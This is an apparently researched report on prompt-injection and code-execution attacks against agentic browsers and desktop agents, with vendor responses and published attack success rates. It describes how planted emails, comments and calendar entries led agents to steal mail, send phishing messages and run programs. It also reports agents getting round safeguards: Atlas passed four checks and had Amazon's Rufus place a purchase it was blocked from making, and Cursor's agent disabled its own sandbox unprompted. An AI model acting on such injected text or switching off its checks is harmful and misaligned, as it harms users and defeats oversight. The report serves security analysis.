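In Zenity Labs' *Claude in Chrome*, the researchers sent the victim an email that looked like a friendly invitation to coffee but contained hidden instructions, some of them in an image. When the victim asked Claude to summarise the latest emails, Claude read the instructions and ran a short piece of code, which loaded a larger program disguised as a harmless software library. The program copied emails from the victim's Gmail account and sent them to the researchers' server. Claude then produced the summary the victim had asked for.

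The same-origin policy did not stop this, because the agent ran the code inside the Gmail page and the browser treated it as Gmail's own. Cross-site scripting also lets an attacker run code as part of a trusted site, but the attacker usually has to find a bug in that site first. Here no bug in Gmail was needed, because the agent's JavaScript tool ran the code.

The researchers used access to the victim's inbox to get into other accounts. They had Slack, X and Claude's own website email the victim a sign-in code, a password reset or a login link. The program read each message in Gmail and passed on what the researchers needed to sign in. For Slack, a second copy of Claude on the researchers' side filled in the sign-in form.

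The researchers also shared every file in the victim's Google Drive with an account of their own. This part of the attack required the victim to approve a plan that listed Google Drive among the sites Claude would use, although Zenity advertises the PleaseFix attacks as requiring "zero human intervention". Zenity Labs argue that the plan would look reasonable, which is plausible, though a careful user might wonder why an email summary involved Drive. Stealing the emails didn't require this approval, because Claude could run the JavaScript without it, even in the mode in which it is supposed to ask before acting.

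Zenity reported the JavaScript flaw to Anthropic on 27 December 2025 and the account takeovers on 12 January 2026. On 27 January, Anthropic closed the earlier report as "Informative" and said the later one was ineligible for its disclosure programme. Zenity Labs wrote in August that the weaknesses remained, and SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking* also describes them as unpatched. Anthropic's safety guidance for the extension lists protections including blocked categories of high-risk websites and an automatic check of each action when Claude works on its own. Zenity Labs do not mention this check, so their results don't show whether it would have stopped the attack.

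### What stopped Atlas and what did not

Zenity Labs' *Grand Theft Atlas* describes OpenAI's browser as the most hardened one the team had tested. OpenAI had blocked its agent from local files and programs on the user's machine and added several checks on what it did online.

The researchers planted a comment under a popular post on X. The user asked Atlas to sign them up for a newsletter mentioned in the thread, and the comment led Atlas to a website that presented extra tasks as part of the sign-up. In one test, Atlas opened WhatsApp Web and sent a phishing message from the user's account to every contact. In another, it filled the user's Amazon basket and changed the delivery address to the attacker's.

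Before Atlas could send the WhatsApp messages, the attack had to get past four checks:

- a classifier that looked for malicious pages
- a classifier that looked for prompt injections
- a test of whether the user really wanted to act on a sensitive site
- an instruction to the model to ask before sending messages

All four relied on judging what the text meant or what the user wanted, and the researchers got past them by changing the wording and presentation of the instructions. Atlas still displayed its red marking for a sensitive site while it sent the messages.

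In the Amazon attack, a hard boundary in OpenAI's code stopped Atlas from clicking the final purchase button, and the researchers spent a couple of days trying to bypass it without success. They then had Atlas ask Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant on the same page, to place the order. Rufus treated the request as the customer's and placed it. SC Media reports that Rufus swapped a cheap item for an Xbox, but according to Zenity Labs, the order was for a tablet, which Rufus wrongly described as an Xbox.

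Zenity reported both attacks on 11 January 2026. On 17 February, OpenAI acknowledged "meaningful risks" from prompt injection and said it was actively working on resistance to it, but did not issue a patch. In December 2025, OpenAI had said that such flaws were "unlikely to ever" be fully solved in agentic browsers, according to CyberScoop's *Researchers discover suite of agentic AI browser vulnerabilities*. The company expected to reduce the danger through automated searches for attacks, further training and more safeguards.

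OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas retirement* confirms that the company has retired Atlas and stopped updating it. An earlier OpenAI notice gave 9 August 2026, four days after the Black Hat talk, as the date the browser would stop working. OpenAI launched Atlas on 21 October 2025, as Oreskovic (2025) reported in *OpenAI unveils its Atlas web browser in a bid to supplant Google*, so it lasted less than ten months, not the 20 months that SC Media reported.

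The announcement of 9 July, quoted by Android Authority, attributes Atlas's retirement to the addition of its abilities to other OpenAI products. Any link to Zenity's findings is speculation. The abilities now in ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, include using multiple tabs and helping users log in to accounts. Zenity's tests on Atlas do not show whether the same attacks work in those products.

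### False entries in the browser history

An agent that can read the browser history can use it to answer questions about what the user has been doing. Zenity found that a web page can plant false entries there by misusing a browser feature that has existed for 16 years. The agent later treats those entries as facts about the user. The entries remain until the user clears the history, so they can cause harm long after the hostile page has closed.

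Zenity calls this technique HistoryFixing. In its demonstrations, Gemini in Chrome deleted running servers in the victim's Amazon Web Services account, Edge leaked the victim's private browsing history, and Atlas added the attacker to a private GitHub repository. Zenity's summary does not explain how a false history entry led Gemini to delete the servers, so it is hard to tell how much the history contributed and how much depended on other content the agent read.

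Zenity says that planting the entries takes "a single click, by the user or the agent". The attack is zero-click in the sense used for agents if the agent makes that click while doing an ordinary task, but not if the user has to make it. Zenity nevertheless presents its whole collection as "0Click Exploits".

Apart from the history attack, Chrome with Gemini did better than the other products. SC Media reports that the researchers could not get Gemini to interfere with local files and struggled to get it to open a malicious address. In Edge, a calendar invite sent Copilot to a website that ran malware in the background. Zenity also used Comet, Gemini and Edge to reach programs on the user's machine, a set of attacks it calls Agent127.

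### Why the companies responded so differently

Google was the only one of the five companies to patch every flaw Zenity reported to it, according to SC Media, and it paid the researchers $1,000. The other companies told Zenity that they couldn't reproduce some of the flaws, already knew about them or didn't consider them worth fixing. Google's record is a good sign, but SC Media does not say how many flaws Zenity reported to each company or how difficult they were to fix, so Google may have had fewer or easier ones.

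The companies and the researchers also disagree about what a vulnerability is. *PleaseFix* (Bargury, 2026), the abstract of a conference talk, attributes the attacks to "design choices, not vulnerabilities", such as Claude's ability to run scripts on any website and Comet's access to local files. Zenity means this as a criticism of the companies, which it says removed protections that browsers had built up over decades. But the same argument makes it easier for a company to close a report, because vulnerability programmes deal mainly with defects that a developer can repair, and Zenity insists that the agents worked as designed.

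Some of those design choices are still easy to change. Perplexity blocked access to local files without solving prompt injection, and Anthropic could require the user's approval before Claude runs JavaScript on a page. Such changes would make the agents somewhat less convenient, and approval prompts don't protect people who accept them without reading. Zenity Labs raises that objection to Perplexity's extra confirmations and prefers limits that are on by default and don't depend on the user's attention, such as barring the agent from a password manager altogether.

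### Takeovers that began with an ordinary bug

In March 2026, the security firm Koi disclosed ShadowPrompt, a flaw that let any website send instructions to Claude's Chrome extension as if the user had typed them. The extension, which had more than three million users, accepted messages from every address ending in claude.ai. One of those addresses hosted a CAPTCHA component made by Arkose Labs. A scripting bug in the component let an attacker run code at that address, and the extension accepted the messages that code sent.

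The attacker could load the component invisibly on a hostile page, so the victim only had to visit the page and did not have to ask Claude for anything. ShadowPrompt was therefore closer to the phone-security meaning of "zero-click" than the calendar attacks were. Training the model to distrust web content would not have helped much, because the instructions appeared to come from the user. The model might still have refused an obviously harmful request, but nothing in the request showed that a stranger had written it.

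Unlike the JavaScript attack that Zenity reported, ShadowPrompt depended on a conventional bug, which Anthropic could repair in the usual way. BeyondMachines reports that the bug affected versions of the extension before 1.0.41, which came out on 15 January 2026. Twelve days later, Anthropic closed Zenity's report as informative. Both attacks could give an outsider access to the victim's Gmail.

Other attacks require the victim to have a malicious browser extension already installed. Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* (2026) describes ClaudeBleed, first reported in May 2026, in which a rogue extension poses as Claude's own website and secretly controls the Claude extension. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research group, found a flaw in Chrome's Gemini panel that an attacker could exploit through a malicious extension to access the camera,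 microphone and local files. Google fixed it in early January 2026. BragJack, disclosed in September 2026, also requires a malicious extension.

That requirement makes these attacks harder to carry out than one that begins with a calendar invite, which may take only an email address to send. Malicious extensions were dangerous before agents existed, and some can already read the pages a user visits. An agent increases the danger if it lets an extension with few permissions use the agent's much broader ones.

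### How far a successful demonstration can be generalised

A single successful attack is enough to show that a path exists. The demonstrations showed that, in the version of Comet that Zenity tested, an attack delivered through a calendar invite could reach a file on the user's computer, and that the model did not always notice the attempt.

Zenity Labs gives much less information about how often such an attack would work. It set up two Google accounts, one for the attacker and one for the victim, and repeatedly revised the invite while testing it against different user requests. It says an attacker can continue until the invite works reliably and then needs only one attempt on the real target. This is realistic, since anyone can practise on their own copy of a browser. But Zenity Labs does not publish the number of attempts, the number of failures or the success rate of the finished invite.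 These figures matter because even an attack that usually fails is likely to succeed at least once with enough attempts.

The result can also depend on details the attacker does not control. Zenity Labs noticed that Atlas was more likely to continue with its attack on a laptop than on a desktop with larger screens. A real victim might use a different screen, word the request differently or have a newer version of the model. For the password theft, the victim would also need to have 1Password unlocked when they asked Comet about the meeting.

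To measure the success rate, researchers would have to stop revising the invite, send it to many fresh test accounts with varied requests and settings, and count every failure.

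## From a web page to code running on the user's machine

Browsers run each web page in a sandbox, a restricted environment in which the page's script can't start programs or open the user's files. To do either, an attacker usually has to find a serious flaw in the browser, and such flaws are rare and expensive. Agents offer a way around the sandbox because they may have permission to run commands, or may be able to reach another program on the machine that has that permission.

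Running code on a victim's machine usually gives an attacker more than control of an email or shopping account. The program can do whatever the user account that started it can do, and it can keep running after the browser has closed. On a developer's laptop, it may be able to copy unpublished source code and the keys to a company's servers.

Researchers have demonstrated three mechanisms:

- The attacker persuades the model to download a program or run a command, using tools the agent already has.
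- The attacker steers the agent to a powerful program on the same machine, which the agent then operates on the attacker's behalf.
- A script on the attacker's page contacts the powerful program directly, so the agent only has to open the page.

Making an agent more resistant to prompt injection would help against attacks that persuade or steer it, but does little against a script that runs as soon as the page opens.

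Many of the demonstrations end by opening the Calculator app. Researchers choose Calculator because it is harmless and easy to see, and an attacker who can start it can usually start other programs.

### Persuading the agent to run a program

Security researcher Johann Rehberger gave an early demonstration in October 2024, within days of Anthropic releasing computer use as a public beta. He had Claude open a web page that asked the reader to download and launch a supposed support tool. Claude clicked the link, found the downloaded file, made it executable, and ran it. The program then connected to a server Rehberger controlled, from which he could send it commands.

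The attack did not rely on a bug in the browser or the operating system. Claude used the mouse and the terminal as a person would, and a real user could have asked for any of the steps. Anthropic had warned that Claude might follow instructions in web pages and had advised developers to run the agent in a virtual machine or container, where a hostile program would have less to steal. The demonstration used a 2024 model, so it does not show how often a current model would do the same. An attacker can also replace the readable request with an optimised patch, although the patches that made agents write terminal commands worked only under narrow conditions.

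A similar attack worked in 2026 on Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent and browser. Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (2026) describes a page made by the firm Forever Security that showed the developer a harmless-looking setup button and hid a command for the agent behind it. The agent read the command and asked the developer for permission to run it. The developer approved by pressing Enter once, and Calculator opened.

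Cursor has its own sandbox for commands. When it blocked this command, the agent turned the sandbox off and tried again, although the page contained no instruction to do so. Zenity Labs would call this a soft boundary, since the sandbox protected the developer only as long as the model left it on.

The attack on Cursor required the developer to accept a request, so it was not zero-click, and a developer who read the request carefully might have refused it. Help Net Security reports that the attack also depends on the model and doesn't work every time, but gives no success rate. Cursor patched the flaw on 1 October 2026, three weeks after Forever reported it.

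### A calendar entry and an extension that runs commands

Claude Desktop, Anthropic's app for personal computers, accepts extensions that connect Claude to other software on the machine. Unlike typical browser extensions, these run without a sandbox and with the full permissions of the user's account. In February 2026, the browser-security firm LayerX showed that an attacker could exploit them through a calendar entry.

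In LayerX's demonstration, the user had given Claude access to Google Calendar and installed an extension that could run commands. The user asked Claude to check the latest events and take care of them. One event contained plain instructions to download and run some code, and Claude did so without asking for confirmation. LayerX gave the flaw the highest possible severity score and estimated that it affected more than 10,000 users and 50 extensions.

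Anthropic decided not to fix it, replying that the attack fell outside its threat model because users choose which extensions to install and what permissions to give them. Users do grant each permission, but this reasoning overlooks that they never specifically approved the combination. Reading a calendar seems safe, and running commands may seem safe too if the user expects to be the only person giving them. The danger arises when Claude passes text from the calendar, where a stranger can often place an entry, to the tool that runs commands.

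The request in the demonstration, however, was unusually open-ended. A user who asks only for a list of the week's meetings gives Claude less reason to act on what a calendar entry says. LayerX showed that the attack can work for one kind of request. Its estimate of 10,000 users includes everyone with the extensions, whether or not their requests would have set off the attack.

Another set of flaws in Claude Desktop extensions had a conventional cause, command injection. The program inserts outside text into a command without separating the two properly, and the operating system runs part of the text. BeyondMachines' *Command injection vulnerabilities reported in Claude Desktop extensions enabling Remote Code Execution* covers a report on these flaws by Koi, the firm that later disclosed ShadowPrompt. Koi found them in Anthropic's official extensions for Chrome, iMessage and Apple Notes.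 An attacker could exploit them by hiding malicious text on a website that Claude visited.

BeyondMachines advises users to update all three extensions to version 0.1.9 or later. A developer can fix a command injection by changing how the extension handles text. That would not stop the calendar attack, because the extension in LayerX's demonstration ran exactly the command Claude gave it.

### Steering the agent to a program on the same machine

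Many developers run tools on their own computers that they use through a browser, over localhost. Zenity calls a group of attacks in which an agentic browser reaches those tools Agent127. The name presumably comes from 127.0.0.1, the IP address for localhost.

Zenity reports three results, each with a different browser:

- Comet gave the attacker a reverse shell through Ollama, which runs language models on a personal computer, and Open WebUI, a browser interface for such models.
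- Gemini in Chrome did the same through a Jupyter notebook, a document whose code runs when someone presses a button on the page.
- Edge corrupted a whole SQL database through pgAdmin, a tool for managing databases.

In a reverse shell, the victim's machine opens a connection to the attacker and runs the commands that come back. Attackers often prefer this direction because firewalls tend to block incoming connections more strictly than outgoing ones. The Edge result was destructive but was not an example of code execution on the operating system.

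Jupyter exists to run code, so an agent that can open a notebook and type into it doesn't need to find a flaw in Jupyter. Open WebUI lets people add their own Python code, which may be how the researchers got from a chat page to a shell. The same-origin policy doesn't protect the notebook, because the agent can go to the notebook's tab and use it as the developer would.

A password on the local tool might not help much. Jupyter normally requires a login, but once a developer has logged in, the agent can use the browser's active session, much as Comet used the unlocked 1Password vault.

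Comet let its agent open localhost pages. Gemini and Edge had blocks against this, but Zenity says its researchers quickly got past them. Bargury describes Gemini and Edge as adding "untethered localhost access" and treats this as a design choice. If the companies had tried to block that access, though, the problem seems to be an incomplete block, which a company can repair, as Perplexity did with its block on local files.

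In CTech's *Israeli researchers uncover zero-click attacks targeting AI browsers*, Bargury says of the PleaseFix attacks as a whole, "This is not a bug we can patch away." But a browser that reliably kept its agent away from localhost would prevent these particular attacks.

Agent127 is harder to assess than Zenity's attacks on Claude and Atlas. Zenity's August 2026 summary of its Black Hat research links to three technical posts on Claude in Chrome and one on Atlas, but none on Agent127. Zenity has not said what the user asked for in each case, whether the local tools required a login or how often the attack worked. The attack works only if the victim has a suitable local tool running, which is common among programmers and data analysts but much less so among others.

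### AutoJack: a script that needs no help from the model

Microsoft (2026) published AutoJack on its security blog on 18 June. The attack targets AutoGen Studio, a graphical interface for AutoGen, Microsoft Research's framework for building multi-agent systems. Developers run AutoGen Studio on their own machines to try out ideas, and its documentation calls it a prototype.

One part of AutoGen Studio starts helper programs that give agents extra tools. The helpers follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect AI models to tools and data. The attack works as follows:

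1. A developer runs AutoGen Studio and, on the same machine, an agent that browses the web.
2. The agent opens the attacker's page. The user may have supplied the link, or a planted comment on a news site may have led the agent there.
3. A script on the page connects to AutoGen Studio over localhost.
4. AutoGen Studio accepts the connection without requiring a login.
5. AutoGen Studio takes the name of a program from the connection request and starts that program under the developer's account.

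To test this, the researchers built a small agent that summarised web pages and gave it the address of a hostile page. Calculator opened within seconds, launched by AutoGen Studio rather than by the agent's browser.

The model only had to open a page, and in this test the user had asked it to. Microsoft notes that its filter for prompt injections may catch planted text that leads an agent to a hostile page, but does not intercept the script that runs afterwards. When the user supplies the link, there may be no planted text to catch. This kind of attack is called a "confused deputy", in which an attacker gets a more privileged program to use its privileges on the attacker's behalf.

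### Why AutoGen Studio's safeguards looked reasonable

The connection in AutoJack is a WebSocket, a two-way channel that a page's script can open to another address. Browsers let a script open a WebSocket to a different site, and the receiving server can accept or refuse the connection. The browser includes an Origin header that identifies the site the page came from. AutoGen Studio accepted only connections whose Origin header identified the local machine. If a developer opened a hostile page in an ordinary browser, the header would identify the hostile site and AutoGen Studio would refuse the connection.

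Microsoft argues that this check fails once an agent runs on the same machine, because anything the agent loads "inherits the localhost identity". That explanation is incomplete, because a browser normally takes the label from the page's address, no matter who operates the browser or where it runs. A page from the open internet should therefore get a foreign label in an agent's browser too.

The post gives the hostile page an outside address but also calls the demonstration a "controlled local proof of concept". A page served from the developer's own machine would have passed the check, though Microsoft does not say this happened. The check is clearly weak against agent tools that open connections without a browser, because they can write any label. It is less certain how easily a page on a distant server would pass the check in an ordinary automated browser.

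AutoGen Studio's general login code runs before each ordinary web request, but it can't control WebSocket connections in the same way. Its developers therefore exempted the MCP connections and left the login check to the code that handles them, but that code never made the check. A developer who turned on login through GitHub, Microsoft or Firebase protected the rest of the interface but not the MCP connections, and had no obvious sign that anything was wrong.

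Taking the command from the request also made sense for a prototype. The feature was meant to start whatever helper program the developer wanted to try, and a fixed list of permitted programs would have made that harder. The risk was tolerable while only the developer could make the request, but it grew once a stranger's page could make the request too, because the stranger could then choose the program.

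The browsing agent gave outsiders a possible route to localhost, which made the freedom to choose a program dangerous. Omitting the login check was a mistake with or without an agent, and having one could have stopped the attack even after the origin check failed.

After the fix, AutoGen Studio stores the program's details on its own side under a single-use identifier and refuses any connection whose identifier it doesn't recognise. MCP connections also go through the normal login check, but this helps only developers who have turned login on, because login can be set to "none".

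### Which versions AutoJack affected

Accounts differ on who was at risk. Microsoft says the vulnerable component "was never included in a Python Package Index (PyPI) release". PyPI is the public library from which most people install Python software. According to Microsoft, the flaw affected only developers who built AutoGen Studio from the main code on GitHub during a limited period.

The Hacker News (2026) downloaded two pre-release builds from PyPI, 0.4.3.dev1 and 0.4.3.dev2, and found the vulnerable code in both. The code took the command from the request and did not require a login. The *autogenstudio* page on pepy.tech, a download-tracking site, gives the second build's release date as 23 July 2025, almost 11 months before Microsoft's post.

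Microsoft's statement is therefore true of the stable release, 0.4.2.2, but not of PyPI as a whole. Its researchers had checked only the stable release. The post is also inconsistent, because it attributes the login exemption to "the version on PyPI" but reports that a search of the stable release found no mention of the MCP addresses.

Probably few people were at risk. The standard installation command ignores pre-releases unless the user asks for one, so most people would have received the safe version. The download count on pepy.tech, about 1.16 million, covers every version, so it doesn't show how many people installed a vulnerable one. As of June 2026, anyone who did had no fixed package to upgrade to and had to get the corrected code from GitHub. According to The Hacker News, Microsoft reported no use of the attack outside its own research.

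Microsoft expects the same pattern in other agent software wherever a user runs a browsing agent alongside a powerful local service that trusts connections because they are local. Its advice includes requiring a login for every such service, limiting which programs the service can start, and running the browsing agent in a separate account, container or virtual machine. Running the agent separately would also help against Agent127, but requiring a login might not.

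### Scripts that read the whole disk

A page's script can also do serious damage without starting a program. In the research that included Cursor, Forever Security found that a local web page could read files anywhere on the disk when a developer opened it in the browser built into OpenAI's Codex, Microsoft's VS Code or Claude Desktop. Codex did not confine the page to its project folder. VS Code and Claude Desktop were supposed to, but their restriction did not cover background scripts that the page started.

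The attacker disguises a software project as something dull, such as a financial report. The developer asks the assistant to set it up, and the assistant offers a link to a page in the project. When the developer clicks the link, the script runs. On Forever's test machine, the script collected login keys and access tokens and sent them out. This is data theft, but the stolen keys could let an attacker run code on other machines.

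Anthropic and Microsoft declined Forever's reports because both products ask developers to confirm that they trust a project folder before working in it. Gal Weizman, the Forever researcher who wrote up the findings, told Help Net Security that an assistant is unusable on an untrusted project, so "everyone just hits 'Trust'". As in the dispute over LayerX's calendar attack, the companies relied on the user's earlier consent, and the researchers doubted that the user had understood what it covered.

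However, Anthropic accepted as valid a report that another firm, Noma Security, filed one day after Forever's. As of 29 October 2026, Codex and VS Code had no fix.

### From a browser extension to another computer

In November 2026, Weizman's *ThisBash Escape* described an attack that began in a browser on one computer and could end with a program running on another. The attack used Claude Dispatch, a feature that lets people send work from a phone or browser to Claude Desktop. The desktop agent can then handle local files and run commands.

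Forever found that Dispatch was also available from an ordinary logged-in session on Claude's website. A browser extension with permission to control that website could therefore send instructions to Claude Desktop as if the user had typed them. As with BragJack, the victim must already have a malicious extension installed.

In the demonstration, the extension sent four prompts handwritten by the researchers, and it automatically clicked the "Allow" buttons on the website. Claude did not immediately agree to install an unfamiliar software package, but it did so after a reassuring follow-up message in the user's voice. The package then opened Calculator. Weizman calls this use of the user's own channel to overcome a model's resistance "prompt forcing".

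ThisBash depended on persuasion, as Rehberger's attack did, but the attacker had a stronger position because the instructions seemed to come from the user, as in ShadowPrompt, and so did the reassurance. The approval buttons offered no protection because they appeared on the website that the extension controlled. A confirmation on the desktop would have been harder for the extension to click.

Because Dispatch connects devices, the extension and the agent don't have to be on the same machine. If someone uses the same personal Claude account on a work laptop and at home, a malicious extension in the home browser could run commands on the laptop, even if the employer strictly limits which extensions people install at work. This makes ThisBash particularly serious for companies, although Forever, which sells security products, has a commercial interest in stressing that risk.

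Forever reported the flaw on 14 May 2026. Anthropic acknowledged it as valid and planned to retire Dispatch by the end of October. In his post of 4 November, Weizman writes that the retirement is still under way and that the flaw can be exploited until it is complete. He says that two other features, Claude Code Remote Control and Claude Cowork sessions, allow the same attack, and promises a separate post on the wider problem. These features are designed to let a website direct an agent on the user's computer, so removing Dispatch alone would leave that ability in place.

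### How the code-execution cases compare

The table covers the cases in which an attacker could run a program or command.

| Case | What the user did | Did the attacker have to fool the model? | What the attacker gained | Is it fixed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rehberger's demonstration, 2024 | Had Claude open a web page | Yes | A program running on the agent's machine | There is no single bug to patch; the outcome depends on the model and its safeguards |
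| Cursor | Opened a page and approved a command with one keypress | Yes | Any program, with the developer's full privileges | Yes, on 1 October 2026 |
| LayerX's calendar attack | Installed an extension that runs commands, then asked Claude to deal with calendar events | Yes | Commands with the user's full privileges | No; Anthropic declined to change it |
| Agent127 on Comet | Not published in detail; a local AI tool had to be running | Yes | A reverse shell on the user's machine | No fix announced for this attack |
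| Agent127 on Gemini in Chrome | Not published in detail; a Jupyter notebook had to be running | Yes | A reverse shell on the user's machine | Probably; SC Media reports that Google patched every flaw Zenity reported to it |
| AutoJack | Ran a browsing agent beside a vulnerable build of AutoGen Studio | No, once the agent had opened the page | Any program, under the account running AutoGen Studio | Yes in the GitHub code; no repaired PyPI package as of June 2026 |
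| ThisBash | Had a malicious browser extension and used Dispatch | Yes, with messages that appeared to come from the user | Commands through Claude Desktop, possibly on another computer | Anthropic planned to retire Dispatch by the end of October 2026; related features remain |

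## Rates developers report and attacks seen in use

The researchers who took over Comet, Atlas and Claude in Chrome revised each attack until it worked and published little about their failures. AI developers are better placed to measure and report how often attacks succeed, because they can run an automated attacker against their own agent thousands of times, with its safeguards on or off.

In Anthropic's own tests, attacks on its newest browser agents almost never work. But success rates depend heavily on how many attempts the attacker gets and who designs the attacks. Published rates for Claude Opus 4.5 range from 1.4% to 83%. Injections have begun to appear on ordinary websites, although most of those that Google found were crude.

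### Anthropic's tests of its browser agents

When Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in late 2025, it published results for four models working as browser agents. An adaptive attacker had 100 attempts in each test environment. Anthropic tested each model alone, then with an older set of safeguards and with a newer one:

| Model | No safeguards | Older safeguards | Newer safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
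| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

The older safeguards did little, especially for Haiku and Opus. The newer ones stopped at least 80% of the attacks that would have succeeded against the model alone.

Each rate is the share of attacks that succeeded among those the model encountered, so a model could not lower its rate by failing to reach the hostile page. The 1.4% rate is per attempt, not the chance that an attacker with 100 attempts succeeds at least once. An attacker who made 100 attempts in each environment would succeed 1.4 times per environment on average, although the successes might be concentrated in a few environments.

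Later results distinguish the model's own resistance to attacks from the protection that safeguards add. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a 2026 summary of results for three Claude models, reports that browser attacks on Opus 4.6 succeeded 80.41% of the time without safeguards and 7.43% with them. For Sonnet 4.6, the rates were 55.41% and 4.05%. Attacks on Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in one of 148 cases without safeguards and in none with them.

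The 8.0% for Opus 4.5 is the share of individual attacks that succeeded. The percentages for Opus 4.6 correspond to 119 and 11 cases out of 148, which suggests that they are shares of scenarios in which the attacker eventually succeeded. Opus 4.6 was therefore not necessarily ten times as vulnerable as Opus 4.5.

In July 2026, Anthropic reported no successful attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent in 129 scenarios. The Decoder covered the result under the headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, which goes further than the evidence. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, zero failures in 129 would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 2.3%, at 95% confidence. They were not a random sample, since real attackers keep looking for whatever the developer did not test.

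Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test. It also warns that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions in some situations. In separate tests of coding and computer use, which measured misuse by users rather than injection, it refused openly malicious requests less often than any other model Anthropic evaluated.

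### Weaker results for computer use

Attacks on Opus 4.6 succeeded much more often when it operated a graphical interface than when it wrote code. In results VentureBeat reported, an attack in a restricted coding environment failed on all 200 attempts, even without safeguards. When the model used a graphical interface and reasoned at length before acting, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. After 200 attempts, the attacker succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

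The last two percentages match 11 and 8 successes out of 14. If the test had only 14 scenarios, the safeguards made a difference in three, which is too few to show how much they help in general.

Mythos Preview did far better here too. With the same kind of extended reasoning, a single attack attempt succeeded 0.43% of the time, about a fortieth of the rate for Opus 4.6. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026), Haiku 5.5, a smaller model released in October 2026, largely matched Anthropic's frontier models against adaptive attackers in coding and computer use. On a separate benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan, it did worse than Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, and most of its remaining vulnerability was in graphical computer use.

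One possible reason is that a computer-use agent has to handle whatever windows and messages appear on the screen, and a planted one can look like a normal part of the task. Most of the Haiku tests left out the additional safeguards that Anthropic uses in production, so a finished product might do better.

### What OpenAI and Google have reported

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an automated attacker trained by reinforcement learning to learn from the outcomes of its own attempts. In one successful attack, described in eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security For ChatGPT Atlas*, the attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked the agent to draft an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead.

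OpenAI then trained Atlas against attacks of this kind, which is sensible but makes later measurements harder to interpret. If a developer tests an agent with the same attacker used to train it, a low attack success rate may show only that the agent has learned to resist that attacker.

Cross (2026) gives more recent OpenAI figures second-hand in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*. The article reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol model resisted 97.13% of indirect injections and 99.99% of direct ones, in which the hostile text is part of the prompt itself. On those numbers, about one indirect attack in 35 succeeded, compared with one direct attack in 10,000. The difference is plausible because an agent has to use the information on a page while ignoring any instructions there. OpenAI tested a model rather than an agentic browser, so these figures can't be compared directly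 with Anthropic's browser results.

Google's security team also treats injection as a continuing problem that a company cannot solve once and leave behind (Gavish, 2026, *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*). Protections in Workspace, Google's set of office tools, may differ from those in Chrome's agent. Gray Swan has published rates for Google's Gemini 4 models, but those too are for the models, not for Chrome.

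### Why the number of attempts matters

Even an attack that succeeds 1% of the time will probably succeed at least once in 100 independent attempts, such as 100 emails or 100 versions of a page. The chance is about 63% (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), by the same formula as for repeated pop-up clicks, 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

Gray Swan's results for Opus 4.5 show that real attempts are not independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the success rates after one, ten and 100 attempts. The last column shows the formula's predictions based on the rate for one attempt.

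| Attempts | Measured success | Predicted if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% |
| 100 | 63% | 99.2% |

The prediction is close at ten attempts but much too high at 100, probably because some situations are much easier to attack than others. Suppose attacks always succeed in one scenario out of ten and never succeed in the other nine. An attacker who picks a scenario at random would then succeed 10% of the time, whether they made one attempt or 100. In the Gray Swan test, all 100 attempts failed in 37% of cases, so the 4.7% average combines cases that differ greatly in difficulty.

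A page that fools one copy of an agent will probably also fool other copies that receive a similar request, so one successful design could affect many people at once. An attacker may also learn from each failure, which would make later attempts more likely to work than the first. But a developer who notices the early attempts can block the page or update the safeguards.

A single-attempt rate is therefore most relevant to an attacker who posts one comment and leaves, while the rate after many attempts better describes someone who can practise on their own copy of the browser. This helps explain how Zenity could report an email attack on Claude in Chrome within weeks of Anthropic publishing rates below 3%. Zenity was looking for an attack that works reliably, and a few of these can exist even when the average rate is low.

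### Contests and independent tests

Gray Swan also runs public contests to break AI models. It relaunched them for agents in October 2026 with $300,000 in prizes (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). Contestants can try ideas that a developer's automated attacker would miss. A contest is a good way to show that a weakness exists, but its success rate reflects attempts by people who chose to enter and were competing for money.

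Gray Swan reuses attacks from its contests in standard tests. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in late 2026, compares models on 17 benchmarks, one of which covers prompt injection. Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that developers can't train on them. This makes the scores more trustworthy in one respect, but it also prevents outsiders from checking how realistic or difficult the attacks are.

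Failure rates differed greatly between models. Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon did best, failing 2.3% and 2.5% of the time within 15 attacks, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Anthropic's models were close behind. Nvidia's open model Nemotron 3.5 Super VL failed 94.3% of the time. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports a failure rate of 64.7% for Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot.

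Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings. It developed 12 of the benchmarks with Nvidia, but Nvidia's model still came last on injection.

Another security company, PromptArmor, claims higher success rates against frontier models from every provider. Its *FrontierBreach* benchmark tests agents on long office tasks, such as analysing a portfolio of bonds and recommending a trading strategy. PromptArmor calls it the only known benchmark to have succeeded against Gemini 4 Carbon, but that claim is no longer consistent with Gray Swan's 2.5% success rate. The two companies used different tasks, attacks and surrounding software, each of which can change the result even when the model is the same.

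### Why academic tests report much higher rates

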